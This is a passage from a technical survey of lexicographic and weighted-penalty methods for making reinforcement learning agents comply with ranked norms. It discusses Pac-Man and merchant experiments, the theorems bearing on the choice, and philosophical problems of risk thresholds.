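An agent that gave top priority to avoiding violations committed about five-sixths fewer of them. Blocking forbidden moves during play prevented nearly all violations, but an agent that had not learned to plan around the norm then lost more than half its games. Neufeld compares this agent to a car that drives up to a forbidden private road before finding out that it must turn back. In a larger maze, where the agent had to approximate its Q-functions, the agent that gave top priority to avoiding violations stayed at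 its starting position, where it could not break any norm.

### Schiehl's experiments

Schiehl (2023), in *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to get past this obstacle with the tolerance method of Skalse and colleagues. The top component is now minus the number of norms violated at each step, and the game score comes second. He trained five copies of each agent for 19,000 games in a small maze and tested each copy on 1,000. The averages were:

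| Agent | Games won | Score | Ghosts eaten per 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, score only | 81.8% | 526 | 586 |
| Neural network, score only | 94.5% | 735 | 993 |
| Table, violations first | 95.5% | 556 | 37 |
| Neural network, violations first | 95.0% | 545 | 1 |

The neural network that put avoiding violations first kept to the norm almost perfectly and still won its games, which Neufeld's agent could not do. Four of the network's five copies ate no ghosts. Training was slow because it relies on the same theorem prover as Neufeld's agent. Each copy took nearly eight hours to train and test, compared with 40 minutes for the network that learned only the score.

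Among the agents with tables, the one that put violations first also won far more games. Schiehl explains this by saying that an agent that avoids ghosts is less likely to lose to one. Another possible cause is the discount factor, which was 0.8 for the score-only table and 0.99 for the other. At 0.8, the 500 points for a win 20 steps away are worth about 6, and at 0.99 they are worth about 409. Both neural networks used 0.99, and they won almost equally often.

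Schiehl also tested a contrary-to-duty obligation. In a short corridor with two ghosts and no food, Pac-Man should eat neither ghost, but if it eats one, it should eat the orange one. When the tabular agent was allowed to stand still, it did so in every game and lost without eating anything. When Schiehl forced it to move, it always ate the orange ghost. Eating the blue ghost breaks two norms and eating the orange one breaks one, so counting violations is enough to rank them, as it was for the white and red fences.

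The results were much worse in a larger maze with 97 food pellets and two ghosts. After 9,000 training games, the network that put violations first won 3% of its games and ate 1,188 ghosts in 1,000 games. The score-only network won 17% and ate 1,080. Since both networks played badly, these results provide little evidence about ranking itself. Schiehl suspects that the network's design and settings caused the poor play.

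The tolerance for violations may also have contributed. According to the thesis, it rose from 0.1 to 1 during training. Each ghost eaten counts as one violation, so a tolerance of 1 is about large enough to let the agent eat an extra ghost for points. Violations did rise during training in the large maze, but in the small maze they peaked after about 2,000 games and then fell almost to zero, which a rising tolerance does not explain. Training the same agent with several fixed tolerances would help show whether the tolerance contributed.

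These experiments all rank violations above the score, but none tests a ranking of norms by severity. Schiehl acknowledges that every violated norm counts the same. The algorithm would accept one component per severity level, but each extra level needs its own tolerance and adds estimation errors.

### Continuous actions and newer methods

Filtering works when the agent can list its actions, as Pac-Man can, but a car chooses its steering angle from a continuous range. Policy-gradient methods handle continuous actions by adjusting the policy directly, in small steps that each aim to increase the expected reward. The algorithms by Skalse and colleagues include methods of this kind, which improve a less serious component under the constraint that the graver ones keep their best values.

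Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LPPG-RL* that existing lexicographic methods either need thresholds tuned with prior knowledge or work only in discrete problems. Their method uses projection to remove the part of each step that would make a higher-priority component worse. They add a technique called subproblem exploration to keep the gradients from vanishing and stabilize training. Projection removes the need to find actions that tie, but the agent still has to estimate which directions are harmful, and rare violations provide little data for that.

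Researchers still use filters for discrete problems. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes a filter with three levels. The agent first minimises expected violations, then non-compliance with norms that it has defeated, and only then maximises its reward. The middle level matters because a defeated norm no longer produces violations, so an agent could otherwise increase its reward by defeating inconvenient norms while its violation count stayed at zero.

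## Whether weighted penalties can do the same

An agent that filters its actions lexicographically has to handle ties, tolerances and a separate value estimate for each component. The designer can avoid this with linear scalarisation, multiplying each component by a weight and adding the results. Each norm then has a fixed penalty, the agent has a single reward, and any standard learning method will work. If large enough penalties lead to the same conduct as a strict severity order, the designer may not need the vector.

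### Why large enough penalties exist

Under the strict order, the medicine robot takes the lawn route. Suppose the hospital instead sets a penalty of c for hitting a person, d for a late delivery and 1 for each step on the grass. The three policies then have these scores:

- Waiting: -d
- Lawn route: 6 - 6 = 0
- Shared path: 10 - 0.001c

The lawn route beats waiting if d is above 0, and it beats the shared path if c is above 10,000. Penalties of 20,000 for a collision, 5 for lateness and 1 for a step on the grass therefore give the robot the same policy as the strict order.

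Suitable penalties exist for every finite MDP. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, so with |A| actions and |S| states there are at most |A|^|S| such policies. Their values in each component form a finite list, and the smallest nonzero gap between two values on that list is a positive number. The designer can give the task reward a weight of 1 and then work upwards from the least severe norm, choosing each weight wᵢ so that

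wᵢ × (smallest gap in component i) > the sum of wⱼ × (largest gap in component j) over all components j below i.

No gain in the lower components can then outweigh a loss in component i, so the weighted sum ranks the deterministic policies exactly as the lexicographic order does. A randomised policy cannot score higher than the best deterministic one, because an MDP with a single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy. For the robot, penalties of 46,000, 23 and 2 satisfy the condition, though much smaller ones are enough to rank the lawn route first.

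This argument can fail when the agent has infinitely many options. Suppose the robot can add any extra speed x between 0 and 1, which earns it 10x points and carries a collision risk of 0.001x². Under the strict order, the robot chooses x = 0. With a collision penalty of c, the score is 10x - 0.001cx², which is highest at x = 5,000/c for any c above 5,000. The robot therefore still adds some speed, however large the penalty is. The difference may not matter in practice, since a penalty of a million reduces the risk to one in 40 million.

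The required penalty also depends on the environment. If the shared path has a collision probability of p instead of 0.001, the collision penalty has to be above 10/p. A penalty of a million keeps the robot off the path as long as the risk is above one in 100,000, but the robot will take the path if the risk is lower. Under the strict order, the robot avoids the path whenever p is above zero, and no fixed penalty can guarantee that. A designer who wants penalties to imitate the strict order therefore needs to know the smallest risk the agent will ever face.

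### Options that no weights select

The convex hull of policies contains every policy that is optimal for at least one choice of weights. A common objection to linear scalarisation is that some reasonable policies are not on the hull. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no linear weighting favours a solution in a concave region of the Pareto front.

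Suppose the hospital has another lawn, with three ways past it:

| Route | Steps on the grass | Task reward | Score with a penalty of g per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the lawn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Across a corner | 3 | 2 | 2 - 3g |
| Straight across | 6 | 6 | 6 - 6g |

None of these routes dominates another. The corner route beats going around only if g is below 2/3, and it beats going straight across only if g is above 4/3, so no penalty makes it the best choice. But a manager looking at the table might well choose it as a compromise.

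A penalty that grows faster than the number of steps can give the corner the highest score. If the penalty is 0.2 times the square of the number of steps, the scores are 0, 0.2 and -1.2. Smith and colleagues favour a similar rule, in which the penalty grows exponentially with the size of the loss. With such a penalty, the robot would have to count its steps, because the penalty for the next one would depend on how many it had already taken.

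Whether cutting the corner is worthwhile depends on whether the hospital cares about averages or individual trips. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between going around the grass and going straight across averages three steps on the grass and a reward of 3, which is better than cutting the corner. But half its trips take six steps on the grass, and the hospital may want no trip to take more than three. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) warns that a plot of average reward against average violations cannot distinguish these two aims.

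The objection about concave regions does not apply to a strict severity order. By the argument about gaps, some choice of weights makes the lexicographically best policy optimal in a finite MDP, so that policy is always on the convex hull. Concave regions matter when a designer wants a compromise between norms instead of a strict ranking.

### How to compute the penalties

In a series of papers from 2021 to 2023, Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues developed a method for computing suitable weights. Their agent has its own objective and an ethical one. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains their central idea, the ethical embedding. This is a single reward that gives the agent's own objective a weight of 1 and the ethical objective a weight of w, with w set so that every policy that is optimal for the combined reward is also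 optimal for the ethical objective. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues choose w to interfere with the agent's learning as little as possible.

Neufeld restates their main result for an agent with one violation component. The result is that some finite weight makes every optimal policy as ethical as possible, provided at least one ethical policy exists. The argument about gaps does not require an ethical policy to exist, because it compares each policy with the best one available.

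In 2023, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues extended the method to several values ranked by priority. Neufeld and colleagues adapted it to norms and called the result ordered normative restraining bolts. The designer supplies a violation specification for each norm and a total order over the norms, and an algorithm calculates the penalties in two stages.

The first stage computes the convex hull using convex hull value iteration, which Leon Barrett and Srini Narayanan published in 2008. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state and repeatedly updates it to the best available sum of reward and discounted future value. Convex hull value iteration stores a set of value vectors instead. For each action, it combines the sets of the possible next states according to their probabilities, multiplies the result by the discount factor and adds the reward vector. It then merges the sets for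 all the actions and keeps only the vectors that are best for some choice of weights. Neufeld and colleagues keep only the part of the hull where every penalty is positive and the task reward has a weight of 1.

The second stage selects the value vector of the prioritized compliance policy, the policy that comes first in the lexicographic order. A linear program then finds the penalties with the smallest total for which this policy beats every other policy on the hull by at least a small margin ε.

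For the medicine robot, the linear program would minimise c + d + g, where g is the penalty for a step on the grass, subject to

- 6 - 6g ≥ -d + ε (the lawn route beats waiting)
- 6 - 6g ≥ 10 - 0.001c + ε (the lawn route beats the shared path)
- c, d and g all above 0.

The solution with the smallest penalties has c just above 4,000 and both d and g close to 0. The penalties only have to supply the incentive that the task reward does not. A robot that waits already forgoes the 6 points of task reward on the lawn route, so lateness has almost no penalty even though it is the second most serious norm.

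The hull can contain up to |Act|^|S| policies, where |Act| is the total number of actions and |S| is the number of states. Four actions and 20 states already allow about a trillion. The automata raise this limit further because they multiply the number of states. Neufeld and colleagues reduce the work by considering only the combinations of states that the agent can reach, and the calculation has to run only once, before training. They still say it takes a lot of computation.

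Value iteration also requires the transition probabilities. The merchant in the case studies learns by trial and error, but whoever calculates its penalties has to know the probabilities. With them, a planner could find the prioritized compliance policy directly by solving one ordinary MDP per component, as in the filtering procedure. Instead of computing the whole hull, the designer could then guess some weights, solve the single-reward MDP and check whether the solution has the right values. If it does not, the designer adds a constraint that rules it out, recalculates the weights and tries again. This could still take many rounds, but each round requires only one linear program and one ordinary MDP.

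### The merchant's penalties

Neufeld and colleagues calculated penalties for three versions of the trading game:

| Test | Norm | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting norms | Reach the market before sunset (higher priority) | 15.5 |
| Conflicting norms | Keep out of dangerous areas (lower priority) | 57.5 |
| Contrary-to-duty obligation | Keep out of dangerous areas | 2.9 |
| Contrary-to-duty obligation | Hand over the goods if attacked | 67.7 |
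| Permission | Do not take wood | 88.1 |

Calculating the penalties for the first test, which used a map with two norms, took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and less than 256 GB of memory. After 10,000 training games, the merchant behaved as the priority order requires. It crossed the dangerous area that blocked its way to the market but avoided a second one, even though crossing it led to more resources.

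The higher-priority norm has the smaller penalty. Reading the penalties as severities would therefore reverse the designer's ranking, making avoiding danger seem almost four times as important as reaching the market. A small penalty for missing the deadline is probably enough because the task reward already favours the market, where the merchant sells its goods. The task reward also favours the second dangerous area because of its extra resources, so the ban on danger needs a penalty large enough to outweigh them. Leaving discounting aside, a merchant that crosses the first area to meet the deadline incurs at least 57.5 penalty points and avoids 15.5, so the trip is worthwhile only if it improves the task reward by at least 42.

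The contrary-to-duty test supports this explanation. The ban on dangerous areas is unchanged, but its penalty is 2.9 instead of 57.5. A merchant that has to hand over its goods when attacked already has a good reason to stay out of danger, so the ban needs only a small penalty. Most of the penalty goes to the norm about handing over the goods, which conflicts directly with the merchant's trade.

Penalties calculated for one map may also fail on another. On the short map with one rock and one tree, the merchant leaves the wood alone only if the penalty is above about 103, so the penalty of 88.1 from the permission test would be too low.

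The penalties may even fail elsewhere on the same map. In principle, the linear program has constraints for every state, but Neufeld and colleagues' implementation uses only those for the starting state. This is enough to select the right policy for a merchant that starts there. But suppose a merchant ends up on the wrong side of a dangerous area with nothing to sell and nothing left to gather. It loses 57.5 points by crossing and 15.5 by missing the deadline, so it will stay where it is and break the more important norm. Including the constraints for every state would prevent this but make the linear program larger.

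### Ranking policies other than the best

So far, the test for a set of weights has been whether the policy that maximizes the reward is the right one. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate argue in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that this test is too easy, because any deterministic policy can be made optimal by giving a reward of 0 for the action it takes in each state and -1 for every other action. They prefer a stricter test, in which the reward has to rank all policies correctly. Training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies it does find correctly.

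Large enough weights can rank all the deterministic policies of a finite MDP correctly, but they fail once policies may randomise. With penalties of 20,000, 5 and 1, the robot scores 0 for the lawn route, -5 for waiting and -10 for the shared path, which matches the strict order. If the robot takes the shared path on one trip in ten and the lawn route on the rest, it hits someone once in 10,000 trips on average and scores -1, which is better than waiting. But the strict order ranks this policy below waiting, because a robot that waits never hits anyone.

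Raising the collision penalty does not solve the problem. With a penalty of a million, the shared path scores -990, but the mixed policy still scores higher than waiting if the robot takes the path on fewer than about one trip in 200. The lawn route has to score higher than waiting, so a robot that takes it on nearly every trip will also score higher than waiting, whatever the penalties are.

Skalse and Abate prove a general version. Without changing the states, the transition probabilities or the discount factor, a single reward can rank all policies in the same way as a rule for combining several rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards also gives that ranking. Under the same restriction, no single reward can reproduce a lexicographic ranking if at least two of the rewards each distinguish between some policies and rank the policies in orders that are neither identical nor exactly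 opposite. The result resembles a social choice theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, which shows that, under his assumptions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

How much this matters depends on how close training gets to the best policy. With penalties of 20,000, 5 and 1, any mixture of the robot's three options that scores within one point of the best has at most one collision in 10,000 trips. The weighted score ranks some of these mixtures wrongly, but none of them is very dangerous. Skalse and Abate ask whether there is a general limit on the harm that such an approximation can do, but leave the question for later work. They also observe that approximating a lexicographic rule with weights requires knowing something in advance about the highest value each component can reach.

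### Giving up continuity

The robot's mixed policies break a standard axiom of rational choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which an agent's preferences amount to maximising the expected value of a single number, its utility. The preferences are between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and there are four axioms:

- Completeness: given two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
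- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

The strict severity order violates only continuity. The lawn route is better than waiting, and waiting is better than the shared path, but no mixture of the lawn route and the shared path is exactly as good as waiting, because any chance of the shared path makes the mixture worse than waiting.

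In 1954, Melvin Hausner worked out what form preferences take without the continuity axiom. In the version that Shakerinava and colleagues state, preferences satisfy the other three axioms exactly when the agent compares lotteries by the expected values of a vector, in lexicographic order. If continuity also holds, the vector has one entry. So if an agent's preferences satisfy the first three axioms but no single utility can represent them, they must be lexicographic. The theorem doesn't cover a rulebook with incomparable rules, because such a rulebook violates completeness.

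The theorem also explains why the exchange rate between two components has no meaning. Multiplying any entry by a positive number, or adding any multiple of a graver entry to a lesser one, leaves the order unchanged. With a weighted penalty, however, changing one weight relative to the others changes some preferences between lotteries.

Shakerinava and colleagues extend the theorem to MDPs with an axiom they call memorylessness. Under this axiom, each event either leaves the agent's preferences about the future unchanged or makes the agent indifferent between all futures. Together with completeness, transitivity and independence, the axiom implies that the agent's preferences can be represented by assigning a reward vector to each step and comparing the totals lexicographically.

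They also study a special case with a single kind of disaster, in which any chance of the disaster is worse than any safe lottery. The vector then has two entries, the probability of safety minus 1 and the expected utility given safety. This would be a poor model of norms because every continuation after a disaster is equally bad, so a robot that had hit someone would have no reason to call for help. The general version allows components that track violations, so each collision can subtract 1 from the top entry and later events still count.

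Giving up only continuity has a practical advantage over the constrained MDPs of the previous section, which also give up independence. Shakerinava and colleagues consider the loss of independence the fundamental reason why the best policies for constrained MDPs may have to randomise or depend on where the agent starts.

The theorem describes the preferences of an agent that has already given up continuity, but it doesn't show that a designer should give it up. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where no objective may be traded for another, and that such cases may be less common in practice. They also accept that a simpler, single reward may be enough for a specific task in a known, fixed environment like the medicine robot's.

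### The dispute over scalar rewards

The question of weights is part of a wider dispute about whether one number can express everything an agent should care about. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising a reward can account for intelligence and its associated abilities. They use a single number as the reward because, they write, "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives", and they regard multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a scalar reward is the special case, because it is a vector with one entry.

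For norms, Silver and colleagues are right about the best policy in a finite MDP, since suitable weights always exist. But their existence doesn't help a designer who cannot calculate them, and weights that work in one environment may fail in another.

Vamplew and colleagues object that a lexicographic order cannot be represented by a single number. This is true if the values can vary continuously, as they do when policies may randomise, but a finite list of outcomes can always be numbered from worst to best. They also argue that animals have no single objective, since food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a thirsty one. This is weak evidence against a scalar reward, because R(s, a) depends on the state and can give food a higher value in states where the animal is hungry.

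Skalse and Abate have the firmest result, but it concerns the ranking of all policies. It does not rule out a scalar reward whose best policy is the right one. They explain informally that some objectives require a policy with memory, whereas a policy without memory can always maximise a single reward. This fits objectives such as maximising the worst-performing component, but not a lexicographic order, which never needs memory in a finite discounted MDP.

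Vamplew and colleagues' practical arguments are more persuasive. They argue that separate objectives make priorities easier to change and help an agent handle unfamiliar situations. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. The system recognises an animal but has never had to weigh animal safety against human safety, damage to products and lost production. If it keeps these objectives separate, it can detect that the trade-off people want is unknown, and request guidance or shut down safely. After an accident, such a system can also report the trade-off it made and what it would have done under a different one. A system with a single objective can report little more than that its action had the highest expected reward.

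These arguments support recording violations separately, but they do not settle how the agent should combine them. Ordered normative restraining bolts keep a separate Q-function for each norm and use a weighted sum to choose the action. If the merchant misses the market, its designer can look up the expected number of violations of each norm for each action and compare them with the severity order. The designer could not tell from the penalties of 15.5 and 57.5 which norm was meant to come first.

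## Strict severity order when violations are matters of chance

Under a strict severity order, the medicine robot avoids the shared path because it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting someone there. It would also avoid the path if the chance were one in a billion. At that rate, a robot that used the path a hundred times a day would hit someone about once in 27,000 years. Under the strict order, the robot would take six billion steps on the grass to prevent that one collision.

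Neufeld and colleagues make this objection in their 2026 paper, using a self-driving car as an example. If the car's most important norm is to avoid collisions and it cannot hit anything in the garage, it will stay there whatever its owner wants, because every journey carries some risk of a collision.

The lower-ranked norms affect the medicine robot's choice only because the example assumes the lawn route is perfectly safe. Suppose instead that the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone on the lawn and a one-in-a-billion chance while it waits. No two options now tie on collisions, so the first norm alone determines every choice. The robot always waits, and the norms about lateness and grass have no effect.

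### Three ways to treat a small risk

Moral theories with absolute prohibitions have the same problem. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Smith and Jackson (2006) imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save them only by shooting the skier, and you don't know whether he is doing it on purpose. If killing an innocent person is always wrong, the problem is how sure you must be that he is not innocent before you may shoot.

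Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the question to every theory on which one kind of reason outweighs any amount of another. He considers three answers:

- Zero tolerance: the priority applies whenever the probability of a violation is above zero.
- Maximal tolerance: it applies only when the violation is certain.
- A threshold: it applies when the probability is above some fixed value t.

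An agent that compares expected violations lexicographically has zero tolerance. Huemer objects that almost any action has some chance of being almost any kind of wrong. For example, anything you do might break a promise you have forgotten making. Maximal tolerance avoids this problem, but then the priority almost never applies, because a car, for example, is hardly ever certain to hit someone.

A reward vector does solve a related problem. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* describes a doctor who must choose among three drugs that would cure a patient but have a 20%, 1% and one in 100 million chance of killing him. If a death has an infinite penalty, all three drugs have an expected value of minus infinity, so the doctor may prescribe any of them. If deaths are the first entry of a vector, the third drug is best. But the vector still rules out a short drive to buy painkillers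 for a friend's headache, because the drive adds a small risk of death.

Weighted penalties can have the same problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, tiny probabilities of extreme outcomes can also dominate the decisions of people who reject absolute prohibitions. With a collision penalty of a trillion points, the medicine robot would refuse the one-in-a-billion path too. But a designer can lower a finite penalty, which is why Huemer recommends a finite weight. If a violation that is certain to happen has weight W, a probability p of that violation has weight p × W. This is linear scalarisation, and it gives up strict priority because enough of any lesser good can outweigh W.

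### Splitting one risk into many small ones

A risk threshold would let the robot leave the garage while keeping the strict priority for larger risks, but the ignored risks add up over repeated trips. Suppose the hospital ignores any collision risk below one in 500 per trip. The shared path, at one in 1,000, is then acceptable. After 1,000 trips, however, the robot has a 63% chance of having hit at least one person, far above the threshold.

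Huemer says that this breaks a plausible principle, "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", under which you may do both of two acts if each is permissible whether or not you do the other. Applying the threshold to the whole series of acts instead would prohibit nearly any system of criminal justice. Even if a court convicts people only when their chance of being innocent is below a thousandth of the threshold, it will almost certainly punish someone innocent over millions of trials.

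In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (2008), Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply that a constraint against harming people protects each person separately, so there is no reason to add up risks to different people. A reward vector based on this view would have one collision component per person, each with its own threshold. A thousand trips past a thousand different people would then be acceptable, but a nurse who crosses the path every day would still accumulate risk, and the robot would eventually have to avoid her.

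Huemer objects to the individual approach with the case of a soldier who can end a just war in one of two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. With a threshold of 10% per person, the shot is forbidden but destroying a city is allowed, because each inhabitant's risk is exactly 10%.

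Chad Lee-Stronach defends lexical priorities in *Moral priorities under risk* (2018) and proposes ignoring outcomes whose probability falls below a very low threshold. Martin Smith shows how much this depends on how you divide up the outcomes. Suppose your friend has a headache and you could give them a random pill from a pile of ten million, of which ten are poisoned and the rest are painkillers. You ignore risks below one in five million. If "a poisoned pill" is a single outcome, its probability is one in a million, so you must consider it. If each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in ten million, and you may ignore them all. But if each painkiller is also a separate outcome, you would ignore those too and have nothing left to base a decision on. Lee-Stronach avoids this by comparing each outcome with the most likely one, but the answer can still depend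 on how you divide up the outcomes.

The states of an MDP are one such division. If the map splits the shared path into 20 squares and the robot is equally likely to hit someone on any of them, the probability of a collision on each square is 0.00005. A designer who discards unlikely states one by one could therefore make the path look safe by drawing a finer map.

Smith's own proposal is to ignore abnormal outcomes, meaning those that would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a well-maintained car would need one. Picking a poisoned pill from the pile would not, whichever pill it was, so splitting the outcome by pill makes no difference. But the transition function of an MDP contains only probabilities, so a designer would have to add a ranking of abnormality and decide, for instance, whether a pedestrian stepping backwards is abnormal.

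Repetition also explains why tolerating small risks tends to bring back trades between severity levels. A robot that takes the shared path to avoid six steps on the grass will, after 1,000 trips, have accepted one expected collision to avoid 6,000 steps on the grass. A strict order would reject that trade if it were a single choice. The designer can either accept some rate of exchange between levels or use a rule whose results depend on how the choices are grouped.

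### The softened order

Neufeld and colleagues allow trade-offs between more and less serious violations. They weight a violation at level k by b to the power k, for a chosen base b. More serious norms have higher levels, and two norms can share a level. If b is large enough, the best policy is the lexicographically best one, but they deliberately choose a smaller b.

For the medicine robot, grass is level 1, lateness level 2 and collisions level 3. Ignoring the task reward, the costs are:

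| Policy | Expected violations | Cost with b = 10 | Cost with b = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 1 late delivery | 100 | 10,000 |
| Lawn route | 6 steps on the grass | 60 | 600 |
| Shared path | 0.001 collisions | 1 | 1,000 |

The robot takes the shared path if the base b is 10 and the lawn route if b is 100. The choice changes where 6b = 0.001b³, which is at b ≈ 77. If the collision risk were one in a billion, the choice would change at b ≈ 77,000, so the robot would take the path with either base, which answers the garage objection.

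The same base also determines what the robot would do if a collision were certain. With b = 10, a collision is as bad as 100 steps on the grass, so the robot would run someone over to avoid 101 steps. With b = 1,000, it would do so only to avoid more than a million steps. It would reject the path at a risk of one in 1,000 and accept it at one in a billion, which seems closer to what a hospital would want. But a late delivery would be as bad as 1,000 steps on the grass, because one base sets the gap between every pair of neighbouring levels.

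The published formula also divides each count by the largest number of violations possible in an episode. If the robot can take at most six steps on the grass and hit at most one person, this division reduces the penalty for the lawn route from 6b to b. With b = 50, the lawn penalty falls from 300 to 50 while the path penalty stays at 125, so the robot switches from the path to the lawn. The assumed maximum therefore acts as a second weight, which a designer could easily overlook.

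### Training Pac-Man with conflicting norms

Neufeld and colleagues tested the softened order on neural-network Pac-Man agents trained with two standard learning algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the Q-value of each action, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly and limits the size of each change. The maze measured 5 × 18 squares and contained 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets, which make the ghosts temporarily edible. The highest possible score was 1,795.

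They built six sets of norms from four rules:

- Vegan: do not eat ghosts.
- A permission to eat the blue ghost, which turns "vegan" into "vegetarian".
- Hungry: eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.
- Penalty: after eating a ghost, stand still for a turn.

The networks were trained on a single scalar reward and did not learn separate values for each norm. Each violation subtracted a fixed penalty from the game score, as with the earlier restraining bolts. Neufeld and colleagues used the separate violation counts only to compare the trained policies.

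Calculating exact penalties from the convex hull was not feasible in a maze of this size, so the researchers searched for good penalties instead. For each norm set, they ran 100 trials with penalties between 50 and 5,000. In each trial they trained five policies, played 1,000 games with each, and rated the average results using the softened order with b = 10. They then trained 20 new policies with the best penalties and tested each on 10,000 games. Testing new policies matters because the best result in a search is usually due partly to luck.

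The table shows average results for four cases. The "hungry" column gives the share of games in which the agent broke that norm.

| Norms | Algorithm | Hungry violations | Ghosts eaten per game, if forbidden | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | DQN | 65% | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None (baseline) | PPO | 73% | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
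| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Hungry | DQN | 12% | – | 82% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | 6% | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 41% | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 4% | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |

(For the baseline, the columns count what would have been violations.)

Both algorithms learned single norms well. Agents trained with the vegan norm ate less than 0.3% as many ghosts as the baseline agents. PPO did less well with permissions. Under the vegetarian norms, PPO agents ate the blue ghost 0.73 times per game, compared with 1.90 times for DQN agents. Neufeld and colleagues think PPO had trouble distinguishing the ghosts.

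The conflict between "hungry" and "vegan" is the main test of priority. "Hungry" ranks higher, so Pac-Man should eat one ghost early and no more. PPO learned to do this, though it ate more than one ghost in 5.6% of games, and in 1.6% it both ate a ghost and broke the "hungry" norm.

DQN did almost the opposite, obeying the lesser norm and often breaking the greater one. It broke the "hungry" norm in 41% of games and ate ghosts in at most 9%, so in at least half of them it did neither. That is possible only if the game ended before the score reached 100. Its results are therefore worse than the 41% suggests, because in those games it avoided violations by making little progress. The car in the garage did much the same, but nobody had imposed a strict order on DQN. Adding the "penalty" norm reduced its "hungry" violations to 12% and raised its wins to 77%. A further obligation should not make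 the conflict easier, so the original failure probably came from training and not from the priorities.

### How much the base matters

Neufeld and colleagues took the penalties they had sampled for "hungry" and "vegetarian" together and found the best ones for other values of b. As b increased, "hungry" violations fell slightly while "vegetarian" violations rose considerably. They conclude that relaxing the strict order can give much better results overall.

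This supports the general idea, but the comparison has limits. The two norms do not conflict, since eating the blue ghost early satisfies both, so the trade-off must come from what the agents managed to learn. The search also used b = 10 throughout, so penalties suited to a much larger base may not have been in the sample. The study did not include an agent trained under a strict order in the same maze.

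The search is also noisy. Neufeld and colleagues tried a second set of penalties for DQN on these two norms. "Hungry" violations fell from 17% to 8% of games and "vegetarian" violations from 0.21 to 0.05 per game, while the score fell by 41 points. By their measure with b = 10, the second set is clearly better.

The order they used allows trade-offs between norms but gives the norms much more weight than the task. With "hungry" at level 2, a rise of one percentage point in its violations cancels out the highest possible game score. Under this weighting, driving would still be well worthwhile for a car with a one-in-a-million risk of collision, but a more dangerous job might not be worth doing.

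Searching for penalties takes a lot of computing. Training one policy for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core, so 100 trials that each train five such policies would take about 2,500 hours. But the method doesn't need the transition probabilities. When Neufeld and colleagues applied it to the merchant's trading game, it found different penalties from the exact calculation but the same policy.

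### Limits on expected violations

A designer can use a constrained MDP to limit the expected number of severe violations instead of weighing them. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) proposes a similar rule for people with absolute duties, under which they discard the acts whose expected "duty value" is too low, then choose the remaining act with the highest expected value.

*Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Su, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a car with two kinds of controller. A neural network drives smoothly and efficiently but can react badly when its sensor data arrive late. A rule-based controller is safer but less efficient. The designer has to decide how long the delay can be before the car switches to the safer controller. Su and colleagues model this choice as an MDP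 with hard objectives, which the car must meet, and soft ones, which it can trade against each other. Their software finds a strategy that meets the hard objectives and balances the soft ones. The strategy may choose the permitted delay at random.

A limit on the expected total is harder to evade than a threshold for each outcome. Expected counts add up, so dividing the shared path into 20 squares still gives 0.001 collisions per trip. The designer must still choose the period the limit covers. For a robot that makes 100 trips a day, even a limit of one collision in 500 trips allows one every five days on average.

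The limit allows trades between levels again, but only within it. Suppose the hospital allows one collision in 500 trips and tells the robot to maximise its task reward. The robot will take the shared path for 4 extra points, even though the lawn route has no collision risk. Beyond the limit, no reward can justify more risk. The slack described earlier works the same way, except that its allowance is measured from the best achievable value.

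A limit also reintroduces the main problem with hard constraints. If every available policy exceeds it, the agent gets no guidance about which violation is least bad. The designer can add a fallback, such as minimising collisions when no policy can meet the limit.

### Priority logics

*Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* lets a designer write priorities among objectives as a formula. Each objective has a score from 0 to 1, and the logic's "and" operator combines the scores with a power mean. Power means are a family of averages that includes the geometric mean and can come as close to the minimum as the designer likes. To give one objective priority, the designer adds an offset to the scores of the others, so that improving them matters less.

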